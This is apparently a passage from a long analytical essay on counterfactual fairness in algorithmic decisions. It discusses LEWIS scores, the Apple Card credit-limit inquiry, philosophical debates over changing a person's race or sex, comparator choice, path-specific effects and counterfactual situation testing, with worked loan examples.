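| Model | "Average accuracy (%)" | Error reported in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| Unaware | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Counterfactual | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Contrastive | 0.937 | none |

The first three figures are identical to the errors, and according to the preprint, its code, data and results come directly from the 2017 work. The accuracy label is therefore wrong, and lower figures are better. If the figures were accuracies, the model with the most information would also be the least accurate of the four.

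If the fourth figure is on the same scale, the contrastive model is the least accurate. Its error would also be only slightly lower than the constant predictor's errors in the two later reruns (0.940 and 0.952), though this comparison is rough because the data splits differ.

The training objective could produce such a result. Chakraborti and colleagues propose minimising the difference between a student's predicted grade and the grade predicted if the student's race or sex were different. Predicting the same grade for every student reduces this difference to zero. The preprint suggests balancing fairness against prediction error, but neither version of the paper explains how the experiment did so.

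The objective also involves only one student at a time, so the experiment doesn't test the conditions for two people. The table contains no fairness measures, whether counterfactual effects, switch rates or margins, so it provides no evidence that the contrastive model treats anyone more fairly than the other three models do.

### Later tools for contrastive questions

Later work has made more progress on explaining contrasts than on judging whether they are fair. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that estimates how likely a decision would have been to change if one attribute had been different. In one example, an algorithm refuses Maeve's loan application. LEWIS estimates a 28% probability that the algorithm would have approved it if the loan had been for furniture.

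LEWIS calculates two main scores for an attribute. The sufficiency score is the probability that people who received a negative decision would have received a positive one with the more favourable value of the attribute. The necessity score is the probability that people who received a positive decision would have received a negative one with the less favourable value. Galhotra and colleagues point out that an algorithm is counterfactually fair with respect to a protected attribute if both scores are zero.

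In the original loan example, the lender approves 80% of men and 30% of women. Taking male as the more favourable value, the scores are:

sufficiency = (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 71%

necessity = (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 62.5%

The first equals the switch rate for refused women, and the second is the share of approved men whom the lender would have refused as women. This calculation needs only the approval rates, not an equation for income. It is valid because sex and the decision have no common causes in this example, and because changing a woman into a man never turns an approval into a refusal. Galhotra and colleagues call the second assumption monotonicity.

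Without monotonicity, we can infer from the same approval rates only that the sufficiency score lies between 71% and 100%. Monotonicity fails if some women earn more than they would have earned as men, perhaps because they work in occupations where employers prefer women. With monotonicity and no common causes, both scores are zero exactly when men and women have equal approval rates. Checking for counterfactual fairness across the whole population is then the same as checking for demographic parity, so the counterfactual conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions.

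Galhotra and colleagues tested how much a violation of monotonicity matters, using synthetic credit data in which a higher age sometimes hurt an applicant. They measured the violation as the probability that someone with a positive decision at a lower age would lose it at a higher one. Their estimates stayed within 5% of the true scores as long as this probability was below 0.25. On real data, both the true scores and the size of the violation are unknown.

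Galhotra and colleagues also applied LEWIS to the COMPAS reoffending score. Having more prior or juvenile offences harmed Black defendants' scores more than White defendants', and having fewer helped White defendants' scores more. They take this as confirmation that COMPAS is biased. The result compares how the two groups' scores change with criminal record, but it does not show what score a Black defendant would have received if they had been White.

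An auditor who can only query a program may accept a weaker test. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes neutralising the proxies in one applicant's file and measuring how the result changes, without a causal model. This can show whether the program's use of those proxies changed that decision. Like LEWIS, the method considers alternative outcomes for one applicant and does not compare that applicant with anyone else.

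*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) starts from two people. Its method takes a description of each person and the classifier's rules, then finds the shortest pair of explanations for their different results. It puts as much as possible into a part that both explanations share.

Suppose a lender gives a high credit limit to anyone who has a mortgage and has never missed a payment. Two spouses have never missed a payment, but only the husband is named on their mortgage. The method returns "no missed payments" as what they have in common and the mortgage as the difference between them. It needs no causal model, but it does need the classifier's rules in logical form. It only identifies why the limits differ, so someone still has to decide whether having a mortgage in one's own name is a fair reason to be offered more credit.

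### The Apple Card complaints

A dispute over the Apple Card centered on this kind of comparison. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the credit card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. In November a technology entrepreneur, whom PaymentsJournal identifies as Mr. Hansson, complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own most property jointly. PaymentsJournal reports that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

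State officials investigated and published their findings in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). They examined several thousand pages of records and ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the Department found no unlawful discrimination. (A later federal penalty against the bank, described in the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, concerned misleading information about financing and refunds.)

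The Department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In each case the bank identified factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories. Sometimes only one was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

These are contrastive explanations of the kind Lipton described, and they seem to be good ones, but they don't establish counterfactual fairness. The original lender in the loan example also treats men and women with equal incomes alike, yet it is not counterfactually fair.

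To apply the six conditions to the Apple Card, an auditor would need to know what each spouse's credit history would have been if that spouse had been of the other sex, including whether the wife would have been the one to sign the mortgage. An auditor cannot learn this from the regression. The Department warns that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, even when a lender may lawfully use them. A spouse is therefore an awkward comparator (the person with whom someone alleging discrimination compares herself). The couple may share a home and a bank account, but the decisions that gave them different credit files may have depended on sex.

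The conditions also fit credit limits poorly, because a limit is an amount. The question was whether one spouse should get 20 times as much credit as the other, and a margin between two probabilities of approval would not settle that.

Within days of the complaints, the bank reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. The women's credit histories can hardly have changed much by then, so the new review more likely explains the increase. The Department does not say whether the original limits were mistakes. It faults the bank's customer service and transparency, including a rule, which the bank dropped, that made new cardholders wait six months before appealing. But federal law requires lenders to explain only refusals of credit, so a woman who received a twentieth of her husband's limit had no legal right to an explanation.

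## What it means to change a person's race or sex

In the loan example, changing a woman into a man meant replacing A = 1 with A = 0 and running the income equation again. But the equation doesn't specify what that change represents. She might have been born male, which would probably have changed her income, or she might have ticked a different box on the application form, which would not have.

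Some critics think the trouble goes deeper than this ambiguity. They argue that nothing answers to the phrase "the same person, but of another race or sex". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A counterfactual has an answer only if someone can specify a definite change to the protected attribute.
2. Race and sex consist of social relations. They are not traits that could change while the person otherwise stayed the same.
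3. So no definite change exists, and the counterfactual has no answer.

### The demand for a definite change

Statisticians in the tradition of Donald Rubin define the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between that person's outcome with the treatment and without it. Someone who took a drug might not have taken it, so both outcomes make sense. Rubin therefore required a treatment to consist of actions that someone could apply to each person in the study. The statistician Paul Holland summarized this requirement as "no causation without manipulation".

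Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, concludes that race is not a causal variable by that standard, though it can still affect how well other things work. A tutoring scheme, for example, might help one racial group more than another. Holland, who is white, thought it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) breaks this reasoning into steps. The first premise is that race is a necessary property of a person, so nobody could have been of another race. Claims about what would have happened if someone had been of another race therefore can't be true in any informative way, and the effect of race on an individual is undefined. The conclusion is that race is not a cause, since every cause must have a defined effect on individuals.

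Marcellesi denies that every cause must have such an effect. Holland also refused to count a pupil's achievement in primary school as a cause of which secondary school the pupil attends, but it seems more sensible to abandon the rule than to deny that achievement is a cause. This reply does little for counterfactual fairness, because the metric compares two decisions for one individual and so depends on the individual effect, whether or not race is a cause.

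In his other reply, which is more useful here, he denies that race is a necessary property, because a situation can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. He nevertheless describes an experiment in which scientists randomly assign embryos to races thirty days after conception, using genetic engineering for the biological factors and swapping embryos between mothers for the social ones. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it seems to break no law of nature. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, a paper on causes that nobody can manipulate, likewise criticizes how Holland's slogan has become a ban on calling race or sex a cause.

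So practical impossibility is a weak objection, but the change still has to be specified. Marcellesi had to specify a day, a set of biological factors and a new mother before his experiment was well defined.

### Race and sex as social relations

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, agrees that practical limits are irrelevant. She objects to the idea of race that the counterfactual presupposes. She holds the constructivist view that racial categories came from history, including slavery, immigration law and segregation, rather than from biology. A person's category has shaped their schooling, neighbourhood and medical care since before birth. She concludes that talking about a white Eddie Murphy is meaningless because living as a Black man in the United States formed every aspect of him.

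The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and walks around New York. A banker lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The make-up changed what the banker saw but nothing in Murphy's past, so a lending program that used only his income would have treated him as before.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) turns constructivism into a technical objection to causal models. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. In Pearl's graph of the case, one arrow runs from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. To isolate the second arrow, one imagines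 that everyone applies to the mathematics department, and compares the admission rate when they all report their sex as male with the rate when they all report it as female.

This calculation relies on modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex. In their view, the perception of mathematics as a man's subject is part of what it means to be a woman in our society. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, "woman" would be a somewhat different category and might have different effects. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion. Experiments on that ion don't reveal the properties of water.

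Their best argument for this view compares sex with earlobe shape. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of discrimination that worries people when it is based on sex, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. It would be that kind if schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers underpaid them. The wrong of sex discrimination thus depends on the same social patterns that are shown in a causal graph as separate effects of sex.

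I find the argument about earlobes convincing, but it doesn't show that one person's membership in a category can't change. Citizenship consists entirely of laws, registers and other people's recognition, yet a tax adviser can work out what a client would owe as a citizen of another country. Changing one client's citizenship doesn't change what citizenship means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept something similar for religion. They say it is easy to imagine one Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, although the doctrine helps to make Catholicism what it is. They answer that individual cases matter to a causal model only as evidence about the categories in general. That is a fair account of research on whole populations, but counterfactual fairness is a claim about one applicant.

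The social-construction objection is also stronger against versions of the metric that hold everything except race or sex fixed. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) argues that Pearl is mistaken to say that an employment discrimination case depends on what the employer would have done had the employee been of a different race and everything else the same. By contrast, Kusner and colleagues' definition lets everything that race influences change along with it.

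Their definition does hold the background variables fixed. The woman in the loan example keeps U = −5 when her sex changes, and a constructivist can reasonably ask what the −5 stands for. If it reflects a former employer's bankruptcy, the same thing could have happened to a man. If it reflects years out of work because her family expected a mother to stay at home, it is part of her life as a woman, and it makes little sense to carry it over into a man's.

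### Which imagined world counts as close

The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed another way to evaluate counterfactuals. In their approach, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when, among the possible worlds where A happens, B happens in those most similar to ours. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that similarity is too vague to settle claims about race.

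An old puzzle about President Nixon shows why simply ranking possible worlds by their resemblance to ours can give the wrong answer. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would presumably have been a nuclear war. But a world in which the button fails resembles ours more than a world in ruins does, so the ranking wrongly implies that there would have been no war. Lewis proposed better criteria, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, but nobody has worked out how to apply them to social categories.

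Kasirzadeh and Smart's other example is Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university rejects. In one imagined world, she stops being Latina on the day she applies, but her school and test scores are the same. In another, she was never Latina and grew up in a different neighbourhood. The university might reject her in the first world and admit her in the second. A causal model's graph and equations determine which world applies, but someone has to choose the model. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that people share one when it comes to race, because they observe society from different positions in it.

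They are less reliable on what counterfactual fairness requires. They describe it as changing a person's race while keeping all their other features the same, and the right-hand side of their formula conditions on membership of the other group. Conditioning in this way would compare two different people with the same recorded features. Their question about how a modeller knows which facts do not depend on race also applies to the correct formula.

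### Replacing one large change with smaller ones

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this dispute. They treat an intervention on race as a "notational shortcut" for a conjunction of more specific interventions, each of which might be feasible even though nobody could carry out all of them together. They also argue that denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive, because claims of unfairness depend on plausible causal chains from race to the outcome, and they cite Clark and Madelyn Glymour's commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. This is a good answer to Holland's slogan. But the shortcut has a definite meaning only if someone can list the interventions it stands for, and Kusner and colleagues' law school model includes a variable for race without such a list.

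Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, start from constructivism and reach a more practical conclusion than Kohler-Hausmann. If race is a bundle of many things, a researcher can vary one that matters to the question, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. Their proposal at least shows that constructivists can use counterfactuals, though Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that only a biological view of race may be compatible with counterfactual fairness.

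Kohler-Hausmann replies that each stick has its effects because of the bundle it belongs to. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, endorses the proposal but suspects that such studies manipulate the conditions under which people encounter race rather than race itself. Both points limit how a researcher may describe the result, but they don't change the fact that an employer called back one name more often than another.

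Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, treat the decision-maker rather than the applicant as the person receiving the treatment, which is a change in the race that the decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in research on causal inference. Greiner's blog post *Timing Is Everything* places the change at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Everything that happened before then is held fixed, so only later events may result from the perception.

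A lawsuit over traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, which Kohler-Hausmann describes, depended partly on these choices. A government expert analysed 20,059 forms that sheriff's deputies filled in after stops, to estimate how being Latino affected warnings, citations and arrests. The judge objected that the analysis did not account for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the deputies. Under Greiner and Rubin's timing, accounting for that behaviour could hide discrimination, because it may be a response to how the deputy has already treated the driver. Another expert had two observers sit in parked cars and count how many of the drivers who were speeding or breaking other traffic laws looked Hispanic. The judge excluded that evidence because the observers had no stated standard for deciding who looked Hispanic.

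Marcellesi has several objections to replacing race with perceived race. When many employers together produce a wage gap, it is unclear whose perception caused it. And if an employer identifies a group by skin colour, the people who suffer are those with that skin colour, who may not be the same people as the racial group.

Classifiers raise a further difficulty, since a lender's program that reads only income never perceives an applicant's sex. The nearest equivalent to the moment of perception in Greiner and Rubin's approach is when the program receives the file. The applicant's income is already set by then and stays fixed, so the original lender passes. Greiner and Rubin accept that their approach depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events. Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness without excusing the lender in this way.

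### Three changes written out

The disagreement is easier to judge when a modeller has to specify the change. The table does this for the original lender, which approves incomes of at least 44, and the woman who earns 35.

| What changes | Moment of change | Categories to define | Parents' group | Decision after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the application | When someone first reads it | Which names signal which group | Unchanged | Refuse |
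| Box ticked on the form | When she submits it | The options on the form | Unchanged | Refuse |
| Membership from birth | Conception or birth | Who belongs to each group, and by what rule | Unchanged for sex; for race, the modeller must decide | Approve |

Researchers can change the name on an application, which satisfies Holland's demand for a manipulation. Sen and Wasow count the name as one stick in the bundle that makes up race, and Kusner and colleagues treat changing it as an intervention on "race perception". Sen and Wasow add that a researcher controls the signal but not what the reader perceives. The modeller therefore needs a list of names and some evidence of what readers infer from them, since a name can also suggest age or social class. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the name affects how an employer reads everything else on the page. An employer may read a year without work as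 travel under one name and as unemployment under another, so the two applications are not identical apart from race. An employer who reads them that way is still treating the applicants differently, which is one thing an auditor would want to detect.

Changing the answer in a form's race or sex box and running the classifier again is called an attribute flip. It is the most precise of the three changes and usually the least informative. The categories are whatever the form offers, and Kusner and colleagues' formula requires a comparison with each of them, so a form with six options gives every applicant five counterfactual records. Everyone in the debate can accept that the flip is well defined, but to a constructivist it changes only a label, not race. A classifier that doesn't receive the answer as an input can't respond to the flip, which is why the lender passes this test.

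**Membership from birth.** This is the only one of the three changes that affects the woman's income, so only this one catches the lender. It is also the one that Holland, Kohler-Hausmann and Hu reject. Kohler-Hausmann uses the 2017 presidential inauguration to explain why the change has to come so early. To work out how many people would have taken the Washington Metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated, one must also suppose a different election, and perhaps a different campaign. Lewis called such counterfactuals backtracking, because changing the present also means changing the past. Making someone white at 23 would likewise require a different childhood. Moving the change back to birth avoids this, but then nearly everything in the file comes after the change.

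For race, even a change at birth may not be early enough, because parents usually belong to the same group as their child. Marcellesi concedes that his embryo experiment does not assign race at all if race is a matter of ancestry. On that view, a child's race can't change unless the parents' race does too.

Kusner and colleagues' rule of adding the causes of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race, to the protected list is called ancestral closure. Following it can reverse the verdict on a classifier. Suppose, as an invented example, that a student lender looks only at the income of the applicant's mother, M, in thousands, and approves when M is at least 55. Let P = 1 if the mother belongs to a disadvantaged racial group and 0 otherwise, with

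M = 60 − 10P + V,

where V stands for everything else that affects her income. An applicant and her mother both belong to the group, and the mother earns 50, so V = 0. If only the applicant's race changes, her mother still earns 50 and the lender still refuses. If the mother's race changes as well, she earns 60 and the lender approves. The lender is counterfactually fair when the list contains only the applicant's race, and unfair when the list is closed.

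Closure extends beyond the mother, because her race has causes in the previous generation. In practice it ends where the causal graph ends, so a modeller who leaves out the grandparents also assumes that their wealth did not result from anyone's protected attribute. The problem hardly arises for sex, because a child's sex does not depend on the sex of earlier generations.

### Which versions of the metric survive

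Holland's position permits only changes that someone could carry out, such as a new name or a new answer on the form. Greiner and Rubin's position has almost the same result for a classifier, because an auditor may vary the protected attribute, or signals of it, in the input. Under either position, an auditor cannot fault the lender for using incomes that discrimination has lowered.

Sen and Wasow's approach permits a separate measurement for each component of race. A classifier's output might depend on neighbourhood but not dialect, and no rule combines the two results into a single measure of fairness to one person. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, offer an alternative that doesn't involve changing anyone's race. It estimates how much racial inequality would remain if the groups had the same socioeconomic circumstances early in life.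 Because the estimate describes whole groups, it can't show whether an individual decision was fair.

Kusner and colleagues' view, which Marcellesi's arguments support, keeps the full definition, including the change from birth. A classifier is then fair or unfair only relative to a stated model, with its moment of change, its categories and its list of protected ancestors. This is compatible with Kasirzadeh and Smart's recommendations that modellers say what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what their random variables leave out, and then consider whether to use counterfactuals at all. *Causal agnosticism about race* advises withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often fail for race. An agnostic could still report what follows from a given model, but could not present it as a finding about the applicant.

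Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject every version as a definition of discrimination. They propose diagramming what makes up a category like sex, then making a moral argument about which ways of acting on it are wrong. They could well condemn the original lender, since low pay is part of what it means to be a woman in the loan example. But they give no procedure for calculating which of the refused women should have received the loan.

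## Which other facts change with the protected attribute

Even someone who accepts that an applicant's sex could have been different must decide which other facts about her would have been different too. In a discrimination case, this decision determines who counts as a suitable comparator.

### Two comparators

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, give the example of a university that grants tenure solely on the number of papers a researcher has published. It turns down Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, and grants tenure to Vincent, who has 18. If Mike is the comparator, Clara has no case for sex discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces mothers' output more than fathers'. If it reduced hers by about six papers, Vincent is the better guide to how the university would have treated her as a man, and her claim looks sound.

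Mike is an all-else-equal comparator (*ceteris paribus*), who differs from Clara only in the protected attribute. Vincent is an adjusted comparator (*mutatis mutandis*), whose other features are what hers would have been if she had been a man. Write x for the complainant's record, x′ for the record of someone in the other group, and d for a measure of how far apart two records are. The all-else-equal comparator satisfies

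d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For the adjusted comparator, one first computes the complainant's counterfactual record x̃ and then requires

d(x̃, x′) ≤ ε.

The two conditions are the same when the protected attribute has no influence on the other features. When it does influence them, the legal maxim that similar people should receive similar treatment doesn't settle which comparator to use, because the dispute is about who is similar to Clara.

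Counterfactual fairness uses the adjusted comparator, but recent papers still describe it as if only the protected attribute changed. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates it by changing a loan applicant's race "while holding all the other attributes unchanged". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires the same loan decision after a change of race or gender, provided everything else stays constant. Yet both papers give essentially the formula of Kusner and colleagues, which lets descendants of the attribute change. The original lender would therefore pass an audit based on the verbal descriptions but fail one based on the formulas.

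### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The choice of comparator determines which effects of the protected attribute count. Suppose the lender starts using sex as well as income, and requires an income of 44 from men and 46 from women. Sex now has a direct effect on the decision, through the threshold, and an indirect effect, through income. A variable that carries an indirect effect, as income does here, is called a mediator.

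To separate the two effects, let a₀ be the baseline group, a₁ the other group and W the mediators. Write Ŷ(a₁, W(a₀)) for the decision when the classifier treats someone as a member of a₁ but the mediators have the values they would have had under a₀. Among people whose actual group is a, Rho and colleagues define

direct effect = P(Ŷ(a₁, W(a₀)) = 1 | a) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | a)

indirect effect = P(Ŷ(a₀, W(a₁)) = 1 | a) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | a)

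The lender approves 80% of men, who are the baseline. If it applied the women's threshold to men's incomes, it would approve 70%, so the direct effect is −10 percentage points. If it applied the men's threshold to women's incomes, it would approve 30%, so the indirect effect is −50 points. Making both changes gives the actual approval rate for women, 20%. The two effects add up to the whole 60-point gap here, but they may not when the size of one depends on the other.

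A third quantity covers differences between the groups that the attribute did not cause:

spurious effect = P(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | a₁) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | a₀)

The spurious effect compares the two groups as they would have been if everyone had belonged to a₀. In an example from Rho and colleagues, a defendant's birthplace is associated with race and influences a risk score. Two racial groups could then have different scores even if race had no effect. The spurious effect is zero for the lender, because nothing in the model influences both sex and the decision.

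Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, explain combinations such as a woman's threshold with a man's income by dividing smoking into smoke and nicotine. A nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke, so each could have its own effect. A classifier's direct effect is easy to measure because an auditor can enter any combination of sex and income. This test is the attribute flip, which corresponds to the all-else-equal comparator. The adjusted comparator also includes the indirect effect.

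### Fair and unfair routes

Some indirect effects seem harmless. In the Berkeley admissions case, Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, see nothing unfair in the gap that came from women's choice of department, but counterfactual fairness still counts it as unfair. They propose calling a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different only along the unfair routes. Changing the attribute along every route gives ordinary counterfactual fairness (*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2022), and changing it only along the direct route gives the all-else-equal test.

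*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes the same idea using the causal graph: only some arrows carry the changed value of the attribute, and the rest carry the actual one. The average over a population has a compact formula in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024):

Δ^ρ = E[Y(1, 0; ρ) − Y(0)]

Here ρ is the set of unfair routes, and Y(1, 0; ρ) is the outcome when the attribute equals 1 along those routes and 0 along all others.

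Someone has to decide which routes belong in ρ. Nabi and Shpitser consider a construction firm whose applicants take a strength test. They would prohibit sex from affecting hiring directly or through an applicant's number of children, but would allow it to affect hiring through the test, because the work requires strength. They would judge the same test differently for an accounting job.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers two default positions for when nobody wants to judge every route. Under the sceptical view, every route from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one that the attribute influences in an acceptable way, such as choice of department. Under the benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. If nobody has labelled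 income as a resolving variable or a proxy, the original lender fails under the sceptical view and passes under the benevolent one.

Researchers also disagree about how to remove an unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser fit a model in which the average unfair effect is close to zero. For a new applicant, they then discard her actual values for some of the affected variables and average over the values she might have had in a fair world. They regard this loss of information as unavoidable, but a lender that discarded income this way would lose much of what it knows about an applicant.

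Chiappa and Gillam instead subtract the unfair part and keep the rest. They must also correct any variables further along the route. Suppose a lender also considers savings, and each extra 1,000 in income adds 300 to savings. Adding back 5,000 of unfairly lost income then requires adding 1,500 to savings. Their method preserves more information about the applicant but requires stronger assumptions. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that correcting one person's record requires equations that represent the unobserved factors explicitly.

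### Three comparators for one loan

The original loan example can show how much depends on these choices. Suppose that half of the income gap comes from women working fewer hours and half from lower pay for the same work. Let H be weekly hours and X income in thousands, with

H = 40 − 5A + V

X = 10 + H − 5A + W

where V and W are background variables. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = 50 − 10A + V + W, which is the original income equation with U = V + W.

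The woman who earns 35 works 35 hours a week, so V = 0 and W = −5. The table gives three possible comparators for her and the original lender's decision on each. The last column shows how many of the women refused would have been approved with the same kind of change, if U is again spread evenly from −10 to 10.

| Comparator | Hours | Income | Decision | Refused women who would gain approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
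| All else equal | 35 | 35 | refuse | 0% |
| Only the pay gap removed | 35 | 40 | refuse | 36% |
| Fully adjusted | 40 | 45 | approve | 71% |

Only the fully adjusted comparator supports her complaint. A woman earning 39 would also have a valid complaint if only the pay gap were removed, because her comparator would earn exactly 44.

A lender that considered hours a fair reason for a difference could correct for the pay gap alone by setting the women's threshold 5 below the men's. If equal numbers of men and women applied, it could keep approving 55% of applicants by requiring 46.5 from men and 41.5 from women. It would then approve 67.5% of the men and 42.5% of the women, and the remaining gap of 25 points would come from hours. The fully repaired lender approves 55% of each group.

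Whether hours are a fair reason depends partly on why women in the example work less, which the equation for H does not show. If their families expect them to look after the children, the missing hours resemble Clara's missing papers. If they prefer a shorter week, hours look more like choice of department.

### Counterfactual situation testing

A comparison between two records can turn on a small difference near the threshold. Situation testing originally addressed discrimination by sending actors with matching backgrounds to the same decision-maker. In 2011, Thanh and colleagues adapted it to search existing records for people similar to a complainant. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, changed this method to use an adjusted comparator. For a woman who alleges sex discrimination, it works as follows:

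1. Compute her counterfactual record as a man, using a structural causal model. In their example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a bank balance of $7,048 becomes a man with $50,796 and $13,852.
2. Find the k women whose records are closest to her actual record. This is the control group.
3. Find the k men whose records are closest to her counterfactual record. This is the test group.
4. Subtract the share of the test group that the classifier refused, p_t, from the share of the control group that it refused, p_c. Call the difference Δp.
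5. Calculate the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

Δp − 1.645 · √([p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k)

A positive Δp counts as a possible case of discrimination, and it is statistically significant if the lower limit is above zero. For example, if the classifier refused 12 of 15 women and 3 of 15 men, Δp is 0.6 and the lower limit is about 0.36. Ordinary situation testing skips the first step and looks for men whose records are close to the woman's actual record.

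Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. Being a woman lowered salary by $15,000 on average, and the lender approved anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance exceeded $225,000. The man in step 1 scores about $120,000 by this rule, so the lender would refuse him too. They report approval rates of 13.5% for women and 40% for men, but these figures appear to be shares of all applicants, because they add up to the overall approval rate of 53.5%. If so, the lender approved about 39% of women and 61% of men.

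They also used the law school survey, with an invented rule that admitted 2.3% of applicants based on college grades and LSAT scores. The table gives the number of possible cases found with groups of 15. The bottom row counts people whom the classifier refused but would have accepted with their counterfactual record.

| Method | Loans, by sex | Law school, by race | Law school, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
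| Situation testing | 55 | 33 | 77 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 256 | 78 |
| Counterfactual record alone | 376 | 231 | 56 |

Switching to the adjusted comparator multiplied the number of cases by about five in the loan data and about eight for race in the law school data, but it made almost no difference for sex. This is because of the effect sizes in the causal equations. In the estimates that Álvarez and Ruggieri published in 2024 for the same law school survey, being non-white lowers an applicant's admissions score by about 2 points, while being a woman lowers it by less than 0.2. The equations are true by construction for the simulated loans but are assumed for the law school applicants, so the number of law school cases depends on that assumption.

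### Cases in which the model was counterfactually fair

Alvarez and Ruggieri emphasise that their method can find discrimination against someone even when the model is counterfactually fair to that person. To compare the two standards, they ran a version that counts the woman and her male counterpart as members of their groups. With 15 neighbours in each group, it found 420 cases in the loan data, including all 376 in which changing the woman's sex would have turned a refusal into an approval. The other 44 were counterfactually fair, and 31 of those were statistically significant. In one, the lender had refused half of the control group and nobody in the test group.

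However, the lender had approved all 44 of these women. This follows because the test groups in these cases contain no refusals, so the lender would have approved every male counterpart, and changing the woman's sex made no difference to the decision. Each woman was close enough to the threshold that the lender had refused some similar women, while the men near her counterpart were safely above it. The result therefore identifies a pattern around her record, and the women with the strongest complaints are the similar women whom the lender refused. Alvarez and Ruggieri also show that a case could arise when the lender refuses both the woman and her counterpart, but none of the 44 is of this kind.

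The method includes a confidence interval because courts often ask for evidence that a result isn't due to chance. But the lender's rule is deterministic, so the neighbours are not repeated trials of the same decision. If the lender refuses everyone in the control group and nobody in the test group, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies complete certainty from as few as 30 people. The formula also treats the causal model as known.

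The number of cases found also depends on k. With groups of 250, the version without the pair finds 534 loan cases instead of 288. As k grows, the groups include people less like the complainant, until one group contains all the women and the other all the men. Δp is then the difference in refusal rates between the sexes, so the individual test has become a test of demographic parity.

### Race and sex together

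A non-white woman may allege multiple discrimination, meaning that she suffered discrimination as a non-white person and, separately, as a woman. Or she may allege intersectional discrimination, meaning that she suffered it specifically as a non-white woman. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognises only claims of multiple discrimination. Legal scholars have worried that this leaves some people unprotected, a concern that goes back to Kimberlé Crenshaw's work in 1989.

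To measure multiple discrimination, Alvarez and Ruggieri ran the test once for race and once for sex, and counted the women who had a case both times. To measure intersectional discrimination, they ran it once, comparing non-white women with everyone else. Among roughly 1,800 non-white women in the law school data, again with groups of 15, they found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination. With groups of 250, they found 40 and 199.

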